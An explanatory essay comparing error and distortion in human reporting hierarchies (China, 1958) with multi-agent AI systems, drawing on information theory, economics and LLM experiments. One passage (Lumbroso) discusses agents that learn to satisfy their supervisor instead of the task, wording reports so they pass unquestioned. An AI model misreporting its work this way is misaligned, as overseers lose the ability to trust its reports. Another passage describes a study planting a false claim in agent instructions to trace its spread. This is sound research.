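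The third result comes from information theory, and its name is the data processing inequality. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. If an office writes its summary using only the report below it, then

information in the summary about the facts ≤ information in the report about the facts

An office without new evidence can preserve or lose information, but cannot create it. If both answers to a true-or-false question are equally likely at the start, a perfect report carries one bit. The table shows how much of that bit remains, alongside the first two calculations.

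| Handoffs | Reported figure as a multiple of the truth, 20% added each time | Chance a true-or-false message is right, 5% error each time | Information left in that message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 91% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 77% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 67% | 0.09 |

The inequality is certain, but it doesn't prove that distortion grows with every level. A level that copies its report exactly loses nothing. An office that receives ten reports may know more than any of the ten people who wrote them, because the limit on what it can know depends on all ten reports together.

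A report can also become less accurate without losing information. If each of four offices adds exactly 20 per cent and everybody knows it, the figure at the top is about double the true one, but anyone can recover the true figure by dividing by 2.07. The provincial reports of 1958 were much less useful because the exaggeration varied so widely between provinces.

### Targets that rise on the way down

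Steady additions at each level are easier to find in targets than in reports. In Xinyang, the Henan prefecture with the inflated harvest projections, three levels of officials raised the 1959 procurement quota by a total of more than 20 per cent. If each level raised it by the same percentage, each added a little over 6 per cent. *Target Setting in Tournaments*, by Li, Liu, Weng and Zhou, describes the same pattern in China's modern growth targets. Each level of government tends to set a higher target than the one it received.

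This is real compounding, but it is weak evidence about reports. A target sets what somebody should achieve, so an office that raises it has not made a false claim about the world. Anyone who has both the original and the raised target can also see how much the office added, whereas finding the exaggeration in a harvest report requires knowing the actual harvest. Raised targets can still distort reports when an official who cannot reach one claims to have done so, because the amounts added on the way down then return to the top as a claim about the facts.

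### Models that rewrite their own text

Researchers who experiment with language models can compare every version of a message with the original, which historians of 1958 cannot do. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. In each round, the model received only its own latest version. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small models with freely available weights. The researchers then used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge how many of the separate facts in each version agreed with the original text.

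In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds it was nearly right, except that there was only one slab and the car had suffered up to £50,000 of damage. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 over a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number stayed at 50,000, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a reader who checked only whether the figures matched would have missed the errors.

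On the news articles, accuracy fell roughly four to six times as fast through Thai as through French. The average slope of the accuracy score for Llama was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai, and for Mistral it was −0.007 and −0.038. (The slopes are useful only for comparison, because a fall of 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would take the score far below zero.) German and Dutch behaved much like French, and Chinese was closer to Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of some languages in training. If so, the loss at each handoff depends on how well the model can do the particular task, and a chain of competent translators could be much longer than a chain of poor ones before doing the same damage.

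More complicated chains lost facts very quickly. In one test, the text passed through both French and Thai in each round, with Llama and Mistral taking turns at random. Only 6.3 per cent of the facts were still right after ten rounds, and 4 per cent after a hundred. With four languages per round, 5.4 per cent were right after ten rounds. The curve flattened in these tests because so few correct facts remained.

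But distortion can also level off early, while most of the text is still correct. A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, but at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. Stricter instructions, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, also preserved more. Mohamed and colleagues' low-temperature test suggests that a chain can lose a little at the start and then almost nothing, although they call distortion unavoidable.

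Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how chains settle in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They took the first sentence of each of 450 texts and had four models rephrase it 50 times. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it usually fell into a short loop. Qwen 2.5, for example, kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the model chose words partly at random, it went on producing new sentences for much longer. Switching between two models did not entirely stop sentences from recurring.

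A stable loop can still repeat an inaccurate sentence. Llama turned the same opening, which did not mention a story, into "The story commences with a prologue", and then alternated between that and a sentence about "the narrative". The addition is trivial here, but a chain of this kind cannot correct such errors, because each step receives only the previous sentence, and nothing in that sentence shows that an earlier step added a word.

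Geng and colleagues give a version of the data processing inequality that applies here. Applying the same rewriting step to two different sentences cannot make the possible outputs easier to tell apart than the inputs were, and usually makes them harder to tell apart. For example, the two sentences might be "revenue rose 12 per cent" and "revenue rose 12 per cent, mostly through an acquisition". If a summariser turns both into "revenue grew strongly", no later agent can tell from that summary which sentence was the original.

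### How a handoff drops doubt

A careful subagent may be unsure of its answer, but the sentence it sends upward often leaves that out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering. An agent may consider several possible answers or search queries, but it usually has to hand over one. It writes the same answer whether it gives that answer a probability of 95 per cent or 40 per cent, as long as every alternative is less likely. The next agent receives a well-formed result in both cases and has no reason to treat one more cautiously than the other.

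In the pump manufacturer example, suppose the finance subagent found two different debt figures, rated the lower one slightly more plausible, and reported that debt is low. The orchestrator then tells the investor that the company could afford to borrow for a new factory. Neither agent changed a number, but the advice depends on the subagent's guess about which debt figure was right.

Shi and colleagues tested part of this idea with Qwen-1.5B, a very small model. The model answered questions that require several facts, using a web search tool, and it answered each question 20 times. If the 20 answers agreed, the researchers counted the model as certain, and if they scattered over several different meanings, as uncertain. They measured the scatter by entropy,

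H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. Entropy is zero when all 20 answers agree and rises as they spread out.

They then trained a second program to guess, from the handoff alone, whether the model had been uncertain. It did worst when it saw only the answer. Adding a confidence score or a description of the doubt helped, and adding data from the model's internal state helped most. It is not very surprising that a model's internal state predicts that model's uncertainty. For a designer, the more useful result is probably that a bare answer reveals so little about it. The experiment measured whether doubt could be detected after a handoff, so it does not show that final reports become more accurate.

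*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, comes closer to that. One model formed several candidate answers from private evidence. A second model received the candidates with the support for each, and later saw new public evidence, but never saw the first model's documents. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the method scored 0.83 with one model and 0.80 with another, while the best of four rival methods scored 0.79 and 0.72. The method also had the best answer score in all eight combinations of model and question set. Because the second model had new evidence, the result is consistent with the data processing inequality. It suggests that inherited mistakes are easier to correct when the handoff includes the closest alternatives to the leading answer.

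### Working to a model of the level above

So far each level has had the goal of passing on the message. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes how distortion compounds when each level wants approval instead. An agent that succeeds by getting its work approved will check that work against its own idea of what the supervisor accepts. Lumbroso writes that such an agent "has learned the supervisor, not the task". The supervisor may be another agent with its own idea of what the level above will accept, and the gaps between these ideas add up.

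Lumbroso gives the example of a coding agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." A merge conflict occurs when two people's changes to the same piece of code clash. The report may be a true account of a sensible decision, or the agent may have written it because supervisors rarely question such a sentence, and the wording is the same in both cases. Lumbroso also cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. To address this, he proposes keeping records of what would have changed each decision.

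The relay formula gives a rough idea of how much such gaps might matter. If each agent correctly predicts 95 per cent of the time whether the level above would accept a piece of work, and mistakes at different levels are independent, then after four levels the standard at the bottom agrees with the standard at the top in 83 per cent of cases. The mistakes may not be independent among copies of one model, which could share the same idea of what a good report looks like. The standards would then diverge less between levels, although the whole chain could still misjudge what the person at the top wants.

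Lumbroso's argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it on a chain with several levels. His main cases come from his own work with AI systems, and he presents them as illustrations. The closest historical parallel is probably Zhou Xiaozhou's account of Hunan, where lower officials raised their figures after superiors had rejected several honest ones. Without being told to lie, they learned what the level above would accept.

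### Errors that spread between agents

In most agent systems, agents read, use and repeat each other's work, so one mistake can reach the same agent by several routes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in six widely used frameworks for building such systems and tracked where it spread. They put the claim, a believable but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated it or depended on it, but did not count mentions that rejected it.

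How the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In LangChain and MetaGPT, where agents work one after another, it moved forward one step at a time. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a central agent directs several workers, it spread to all the agents as soon as the central agent accepted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the six frameworks. Some of these included an agent assigned to review the others' work, but that did not reliably stop the spread.

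Repeated exposure helps to explain the speed. Suppose that an agent adopts a false claim with probability b each time it reads a colleague who believes it. If k colleagues repeat the claim, the agent's chance of adopting it in that round is

1 − (1 − b)^k

Xie and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their results. For the layout in which agents broadcast to each other, b was 0.37, so three agents that believed the claim would persuade a fourth about 75 per cent of the time. An agent that had already adopted the claim had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of dropping it in each round. The formula treats the three agents as three separate chances to persuade the fourth, even though all three are repeating one original mistake.

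The most relevant test for reports that travel upward varied where the error began. When a false claim started with the central agent, it reached all the agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When it started with a worker, on average only 9.7 per cent of agents adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. This is evidence against the view that every level adds distortion, because the central agent seems to have stopped more errors than it passed on.

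The measure counts agents, so it does not show how often the worker's claim ended up in the final answer, which may be the only place where it matters. The planted claim was also in an agent's instructions, which models generally treat as more authoritative than a web page, so an ordinary mistake might spread less. Xie and colleagues also tested corrections at different times, and found that a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at step 6. These figures measure how much bad work had built up before the correction, which would rise with time in almost any system, so they do not show that early correction is easier.

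In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) measured slower growth, without planting a chosen claim for every agent to encounter. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions and read each other's answers over five rounds. False claims grew by a factor of 1.34, or about 6 per cent a round if the growth was even. A defence that checked claims against outside sources and isolated unreliable agents reduced the factor to 1.08. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the factor was 1.45 without the defence and 1.12 with it. Even without the defence, the system was right about 81 per cent of the time. The agents discussed answers as equals, so the growth came from repeated conversation rather than extra levels of reporting.

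### How closely an orchestrator resembles these chains

A fair objection is that real chains are much shorter than the 100 round trips in which a news story was translated into Thai and back. Codex allows one level of subagents by default, and even the deepest chain in Claude Code has six handoffs, the same number of steps as three round trips in the translation experiment. The lorry story was still mostly right after two round trips. The models in these experiments were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the orchestrators people use in 2026 are far more capable.

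An orchestrator also usually keeps the user's original question and can often open the documents that a subagent used. The rewriting chains had neither advantage, because the researchers made them memoryless to isolate what repeated processing does to a text. The formula for a relayed message has the same limitation, since it assumes that each office sees only the message.

Still, these chains may understate the loss in multi-agent systems, because the translation prompts required the model to preserve all the original meaning, whereas a subagent's job is to leave most of it out. If the finance subagent in the pump example reads forty documents and returns two sentences, it discards more in a single handoff than Llama lost in many rounds of translation through French. The fact that the growth came from buying a rival is gone after the first step, so it makes little difference to the investor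 whether the chain then has one more level or five.

This also suggests why loss might level off in practice. The first summary reduces forty documents to two sentences, which the next agent can pass on almost whole. Similarly, once "debt is probably low" has become "debt is low", later levels have no "probably" left to remove. But later agents can keep drawing new conclusions from the mistake, such as a five-year forecast or a plan to borrow. So the formulas with a constant error at each level probably exaggerate how much information the upper levels lose, and are probably of little use for estimating how much damage those levels do with a mistake they have inherited.

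## The view that higher levels can correct what they receive

In the formulas for relayed messages, each office copies a single message and sometimes gets it wrong. Real offices see several reports at once, remember earlier ones and can ask questions. Downs expected distortion to accumulate, but in *Inside Bureaucracy* he also describes how officials fight it by discounting reports, setting up overlapping channels and bypassing the levels in between.

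### Discounting, overlapping channels and bypassing levels

Downs called discounting "counter-biasing". An official who knows that subordinates overstate their results by about a fifth divides their figures by 1.2. Officials often know roughly how much to correct, because many of them once held their subordinates' jobs.

Discounting removes the average bias but leaves the differences between reporters. Suppose counties inflate their harvests by between 0 and 40 per cent, and the prefecture divides every figure by 1.2. The corrected figures then range from 17 per cent too low to 17 per cent too high. This is an improvement, because the errors now partly cancel when the prefecture adds up the counties.

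An average correction helps less when the leader has to make a separate decision about each reporter. In 1958 Beijing's safety margin of 12 per cent was far too small. If Beijing had known the right average correction for the 22 provinces and divided every provincial figure by 2.24, the total would have been correct, but Jilin would have appeared to harvest only half of its real crop and Shandong about 80 per cent more than it really did. Procurement quotas based on these figures would still have taken far too much from Shandong.

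With overlapping channels, two or more offices report on the same thing. If each of two offices independently has a 40 per cent chance of hiding a food shortage, there is only a 16 per cent chance that the leader hears nothing. When their reports disagree, the leader also knows where to look. China's two sets of provincial reports offered little of this protection, because both relied on the same county returns.

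A leader can also bypass levels by visiting or talking to people much further down. In the earlier example of offices that sometimes turn bad news into good, the chance that a report of hunger reaches the leader intact rises from 41 to 64 per cent when the chain is cut from four handoffs to two. Bypassing levels takes up the leader's time or, for an orchestrator that opens the documents itself, space in its context window.

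### When a middleman makes reports more informative

All three remedies assume that the superior wants the truth and that the subordinates are the obstacle. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies a chain in which a sender who knows the facts passes a message through one or more intermediaries to a receiver, who acts on it. Everyone in the chain wants to influence the final decision. Cheap talk is the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify.

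If everyone always responds to the same message in the same way, intermediaries cannot improve communication, and their order makes no difference. But if an intermediary who hears the same report sometimes passes on one message and sometimes another, the order can matter, and a chain can convey more than a direct conversation.

This example uses the formulas in Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011). Suppose the harvest, θ, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The centre wants to plan for θ, while a county official wants it to plan for θ + 0.3. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual plan and the plan they want.

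If the official reports directly to the centre, no information gets through. Wherever the two of them draw the line between a "low" and a "high" harvest, the official gains by reporting "high" for harvests just below it. The centre therefore ignores the reports and plans for 0.5 every year. (With a bias below 0.25, the official could convey something directly.)

Now put a cautious prefect between them, who wants the centre to plan for θ − 0.1. In the resulting equilibrium:

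- The official reports "low" if the harvest is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise.
- The prefect always passes on "low", but changes "high" to "low" 37.5 per cent of the time.
- The centre plans for 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high".

The prefect's interference makes the official more willing to admit a bad harvest. If the prefect passed on every report faithfully, the centre would plan for 0.1 when it heard "low". An official with a harvest of 0.15, who wants a plan of 0.45, would then rather say "high". But because the prefect interferes, some "low" reports come from good harvests, so the centre plans for 0.4 when it hears "low". That is close enough to 0.45 for the official to be willing to say "low".

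The gain is modest, a 12 per cent fall in the centre's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.073. It depends on the prefect leaning the opposite way from the official. In the equilibria that Ambrus and colleagues solve in full, a prefect who shared the official's taste for high figures could not reduce the error. Most of the Chinese chain in 1958 favoured high figures.

Ambrus and colleagues argue that the prefect doesn't have to choose at random which 37.5 per cent of reports to alter. The others only need to be slightly unsure how cautious the prefect is. More cautious prefects will lower the report and less cautious ones will pass it on, and the centre can't tell which kind it is dealing with. This makes the result more believable, though everyone still needs a good idea of everyone else's bias.

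The appendix also has an example that supports overlapping channels. A sender with a small bias of 0.1 reports through intermediaries with a very large bias of 0.8. A single intermediary would always say "high", so the receiver would learn nothing. But if the sender reports to two intermediaries at once, and each reports separately to the receiver, the message can arrive intact. If their reports disagree, the receiver assumes the true value is zero and acts on that, which both intermediaries would strongly dislike. Neither therefore gains by lying alone, but both would gain by lying together, so the arrangement works only if they don't coordinate.

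Other models suggest that the number of levels matters less than who occupies them. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, models a manager who decides which employees talk to whom. The best design groups employees with similar biases and, under simple conditions, has a single intermediary who reports to the manager. Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, lets each person in a chain conceal information. When the leader has only two options, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information reaches the leader, regardless of how many others are in the chain. These results are evidence against the idea that every level loses a fixed amount of information, but they give little support for tall hierarchies.

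### How often a level catches errors and how often it adds them

A simpler model leaves out motives. Suppose a share w of the items in a report is wrong. The next level corrects each wrong item with probability d and spoils each right item with probability a. The share wrong after that level is

next w = (1 − d) × w + a × (1 − w)

The share stops changing when the number of items corrected equals the number spoiled, which happens at

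w = a / (a + d)

Each level multiplies the distance from this value by 1 − a − d, so a long chain approaches it whatever share of errors it started with. The two chains in the table differ only in how many errors they catch. Both start with 20 per cent of items wrong and spoil 5 per cent of right items at each level.

| Levels passed | Share wrong if each level catches 50% of errors | Share wrong if each level catches 10% of errors |
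|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 22% |
| 2 | 11% | 24% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 28% |
| Very many | 9.1% | 33% |

The good checkers make most of their corrections in the first two levels. The same checkers can make a report worse if it has few errors to begin with. If only 2 per cent of the items were wrong, a level that corrects half the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the right items would raise the share wrong to 5.9 per cent, because there are so many more right items to spoil. To break even at 2 per cent, a level must be 49 times as likely to correct a wrong item as to spoil a right one.

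The earlier formula for a relayed true-or-false message is the special case in which a and d are equal, which is why accuracy there drifts towards 50 per cent. An office that has only the message cannot treat right and wrong messages differently, so for it a and d are always equal. To do better, it needs other information, such as a second report, background knowledge or access to the original documents. The model somewhat overestimates how well the upper levels correct errors, because it assumes that errors missed by one level are no harder for the next to catch.

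### An experiment with five ways of organising agents

Kim and colleagues measured what orchestrators do to errors. They published their study in December 2025 and extended it in 2026 to 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six task sets covered web research, financial analysis, office work, planning in the game Minecraft, fixing software bugs and operating a computer through text commands. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and about the same budget, 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt on average, so the agents in a team had to divide what a single agent could use alone.

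| Arrangement | How it works | Success rate | Trace-level error amplification | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 0.466 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them | 0.370 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate | 0.477 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work | 0.463 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
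| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs subagents that can also message each other | 0.452 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The paper's best-known result is the drop in error amplification from 17.2 without a checker to 4.4 with an orchestrator. The single agents failed at 53 per cent of their tasks, so no system could have failed more than 1.9 times as often. The figures therefore do not mean that agents without a checker make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent, or that an orchestrator prevents three-quarters of them.

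The trace-level figure instead measures how much extra computation comes from coordination failures. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the text the agents produce while working, and use one value per arrangement for all tasks. The independent agents have the highest value, which is puzzling. Elsewhere the paper records no coordination failures for them, because they don't coordinate.

Kim and colleagues also define a task-level ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for orchestrated ones. So an orchestrator was clearly better than no checking, but the orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as one agent working alone. This comparison may slightly overstate how well the orchestrated teams did, because the rates of 0.466 for single agents and 0.463 for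 orchestrated teams match the averages for four of the six task sets. Including the other two, the bug-fixing and text-command tasks, gives about 0.46 and 0.44.

Error amplification did not help predict success either. In a regression that also included the model's ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination, its coefficient was close to zero (p = 0.658, so chance could easily produce one as large). Amplification may have done more harm on tasks that single agents already handled well (p = 0.022), but that result is not significant after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested. Amplification also took only five values, one per arrangement, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between arrangements.

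The better evidence for correction is the rate of factual errors. When agents checked each other's work, it fell by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent in financial analysis, where figures are easy to compare. With independent agents, it rose by 4.6 per cent. With an orchestrator, contradictions fell from a baseline of 12.3–18.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent, and numerical errors fell from 20.9–24.1 per cent to 18.3 per cent.

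Omissions fell the most, to 8.3 per cent from a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. An omission here means that an agent failed to use something established earlier in the task. This differs from the pump manufacturer example, in which the subagent never told the orchestrator about the acquisition.

Orchestrators greatly reduced factual errors but didn't complete more tasks. The most likely reason is the fixed budget. Orchestrated teams took nearly four times as many turns as single agents, so each turn had to be shorter, and some of the reasoning went into messages.

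The average also hides large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, orchestration raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631. One subagent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, orchestration lowered the success rate from 0.568 to 0.282. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

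Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of the tasks. The model of catching and spoiling gives a reason to expect some such threshold, because better work contains fewer errors to catch and more correct material to spoil. The exact number is less certain, because the statistical interaction behind it weakens to p = 0.105 when the analysis accounts for having only six task sets. However, the two sets added in 2026 mostly fit the threshold.

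How much orchestration helps may also depend on the generation of models. In the main experiment, it had almost no effect on web research. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the same task set, orchestration raised the success rate from 0.45 to 0.48 with GPT-5.2, from 0.36 to 0.44 with Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.34 to 0.48 with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures come from one set of 100 questions, but they suggest that the average result for older models may understate what orchestrators can do now.

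### Anthropic and Cognition

Companies that build agents have disagreed about whether to use orchestrators. On 12 June 2025, Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), which argues against using them. Anthropic published an account of its research system the next day.

Yan argues that agents need to share context, and that every action carries implicit decisions. For example, an orchestrator might split the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. If one builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros and the other builds a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game, the orchestrator then has to combine them. Yan concluded that in 2025, agents working together resulted in "fragile systems".

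Giving every subagent the full history only partly helps. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) explains that subagents should see everything the main agent has seen and done. But subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's decisions, so they may choose different coding styles, rely on different software interfaces or write the same function twice.

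Incompatible assumptions are harder for an orchestrator to correct than factual errors. If two subagents report different revenue figures for the same year, the orchestrator can look up the right one. But when two halves of a program rest on incompatible assumptions, each half may be good by itself, and the orchestrator can fix the conflict only by having one of them redone.

Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on its internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among the subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

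Much of this gain probably came from reading more. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of a separate web-search test, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The extra reading would explain why Kim and colleagues, unlike Anthropic, found almost no benefit from an orchestrator in web research in their main experiment, which gave teams and single agents equal budgets. Using more tokens still helps when the material does not fit into one context window, but that isn't evidence that the lead agent corrects its subagents.

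Human testers noticed that Anthropic's early agents tended to choose content farms, websites that produce low-quality text to attract search traffic, over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers, that ranked lower in the search results. Anthropic corrected this by adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions.

The two companies agreed more than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic wrote in the same post that most coding tasks were a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because fewer parts of the work can be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. In a later post, Cognition restated its two principles but accepted extra agents for research and review, as long as only one agent writes. Anthropic has since moved towards using more agents for coding, including the reviewers with their own checkers that it suggests for Claude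 Code.

Both companies therefore now see a use for agents that check code. Such a reviewer can read the code itself and run tests on it, so it has much better evidence than an orchestrator that receives only a summary.

### Orchestrators as the point of failure

An orchestrator can also be the weakest part of the system. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of failed tasks in multi-agent systems for research, coding, web browsing and document search. The orchestrator caused most of the failures, and subagents caused only 32.4 per cent.

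That split depends partly on how one assigns blame. If a subagent makes a mistake and the orchestrator accepts it, either could count as the cause. The orchestrator also makes more of the decisions that affect the whole task, so it has more chances to make the task fail. But the finding is a useful warning against treating the top level only as a checker. In the earlier model's terms, the top level has its own rate of spoiling correct work, and everything passes through it.

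Zhu and colleagues think the main cause is that the orchestrator's context fills up. They used entropy to measure how undecided it was about which of seven subagents to call next. The maximum, when all seven seem equally suitable, is about 2.8 bits. They model its average path over time t as

H(t) = A × e^(−γt) × sin(ωt + φ) + β × ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first part is a wave that dies away as the orchestrator works out how to solve the task. The part with β grows slowly as reports pile up in the orchestrator's context, and H₀ is a constant level of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues report that the curve fits the behaviour of real orchestrators. But a curve with six adjustable numbers can fit many short series, and their tasks ran for at most 20 steps, so a good fit only weakly supports the explanation.

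They also found that models that reason at length often did well on isolated tasks but failed as orchestrators, and they attribute this to the same crowding of the context. If they are right, an orchestrator faces a limit like the one Downs described for officials. It needs detailed reports to catch mistakes, but the more detail it takes in, the harder it is to keep track of the whole task.

### Asking questions at the handoff

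One way round this limit is to keep reports short and ask about the doubtful ones. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs of agents at work and sorted the errors in the messages that agents passed to each other:

| Error at the handoff | Share |
|---|---|
| A wrong intermediate result that the next agent treats as true | 36.8% |
| A missing detail, such as a unit or a condition | 29.1% |
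| A name or reference that two agents understand differently | 27.3% |
| A task sent to an agent that lacks the skill for it | 6.8% |

They then trained a small module, AgentAsk, to read each message and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. It first learned from examples produced by a stronger model. Further training rewarded it for questions that settled the matter and penalised it for asking too often or for questions that led to another question. Across five sets of test problems, AgentAsk raised accuracy by up to 4.69 per cent and added less than 10 per cent to cost and delay.

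An orchestrator can learn more by asking a question than by rereading a summary, because the question goes back to an agent that may still have the documents. The data processing inequality limits what the orchestrator can learn from the sentence "revenue rose 12 per cent", but the limit does not apply if it asks the agent whether the company made any acquisitions. But it is hard to know what to ask when nothing in the sentence looks wrong. A fixed list of questions for every financial summary would have caught this omission.

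Officials in China used the same remedy, with mixed results. In Xinyang, Zhang Shufan's requests for new numbers brought the counties' projections much closer to the real harvest. In Hunan, by Zhou Xiaozhou's account, superiors sent figures back as too low, which made the reports worse.

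## The view that shared errors matter more than the number of levels

People who hold this view think shared errors are the main limit on groups of AI agents. Asking a subagent a question, or having a second one check its work, helps only if the new answer doesn't repeat the original error. If every agent misreads the same table, it makes little difference whether their reports pass through one level or five.

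### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose N reporters estimate the same quantity, such as a company's revenue growth, and somebody averages their estimates. If the reporters are about equally good, the expected squared error of the average is

mean squared error = b² + σ² / N_eff

Here b is the bias, the amount by which the reporters are too high or too low on average, and σ is the standard deviation of the rest of their error. N_eff is the effective number of reporters, which is how many fully independent reporters would be as informative as the ones at hand:

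N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two reporters' errors. At ρ = 0 their errors are unrelated and N_eff equals N. At ρ = 1 they all make the same error and count as one reporter. The formula comes from survey research, where ten people from one household usually tell a pollster less than ten people from different households.

With 30 copies of a model and ρ = 0.5, N_eff is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. A thousand copies would still give an N_eff slightly below 2, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

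Suppose that the bias is 3 percentage points and σ is 4 points.

| Reporters | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 5.0 |
| 30, independent | 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 30, with ρ = 0.5 | 9 + 8.3 = 17.3 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited, with ρ = 0.5 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 4.1 |

Averaging reports from thirty independent reporters removes nearly all the noise but leaves the 3 points of bias. If the reporters' errors are correlated, averaging also leaves about half of the squared error not due to bias.

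On any single question, an error that every copy makes counts as part of b, even if such errors would cancel out over many questions.

### Why a vote settles on the most frequent answer

Voting has a similar limit. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers to each question are all the same. A majority of five copies is right 68 per cent of the time on the first question and 32 per cent on the second. With 101 copies, these figures become about 98 and 2 per cent. Adding copies makes the result on each question more predictable, but average accuracy over the two questions stays at 50 per cent.

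As a team of copies grows, its vote approaches whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Voting therefore helps only on questions where the right answer is the most frequent one but single copies sometimes miss it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give an upper limit for answers that are simply right or wrong. If p is the average accuracy of a single copy, then even a very large vote can change it by at most

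2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, that is 10 percentage points.

### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested these formulas on 13 open-weight models, in teams of up to 30 copies. Five sets of questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. A sixth set contained Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody is likely to have looked up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference.

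On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34 per cent of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54 per cent of the time. Voting closed almost none of that gap, since going from 2 to 30 copies raised accuracy by 0.3 points on this set and by no more than 1.3 points on any of the five sets. The average correlation between errors was 0.78. Predictions based on each model's most frequent answers came within half a point of the actual results on average.

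Larger teams also did little to improve estimation. Errors that all copies of a model shared on a given problem made up about 87 per cent of the squared error, and averaging cut the typical error by only about 6 per cent. These figures are consistent, because removing the other 13 per cent entirely would cut the typical error by about 7 per cent. The shared errors were large, typically a factor of about a hundred. About a quarter of the reference answers looked implausible, but when those problems were excluded, shared errors still made up 82 per cent of the squared error.

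The researchers also let copies read each other's answers and revise their own. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy for teams of five rose from 34 to 62 per cent over three rounds. But the gain was 26.5 points with one other copy and 26.6 with 29, so the number of copies hardly mattered. The prompts had asked for the answer before any explanation, and much of the gain probably came from being able to reason before answering again. The researchers didn't test copies revising alone, which would have separated this effect from that of reading other answers. On the Fermi problems, where no intermediate step shows that an estimate is a hundred times too high, revision changed accuracy by less than a point.

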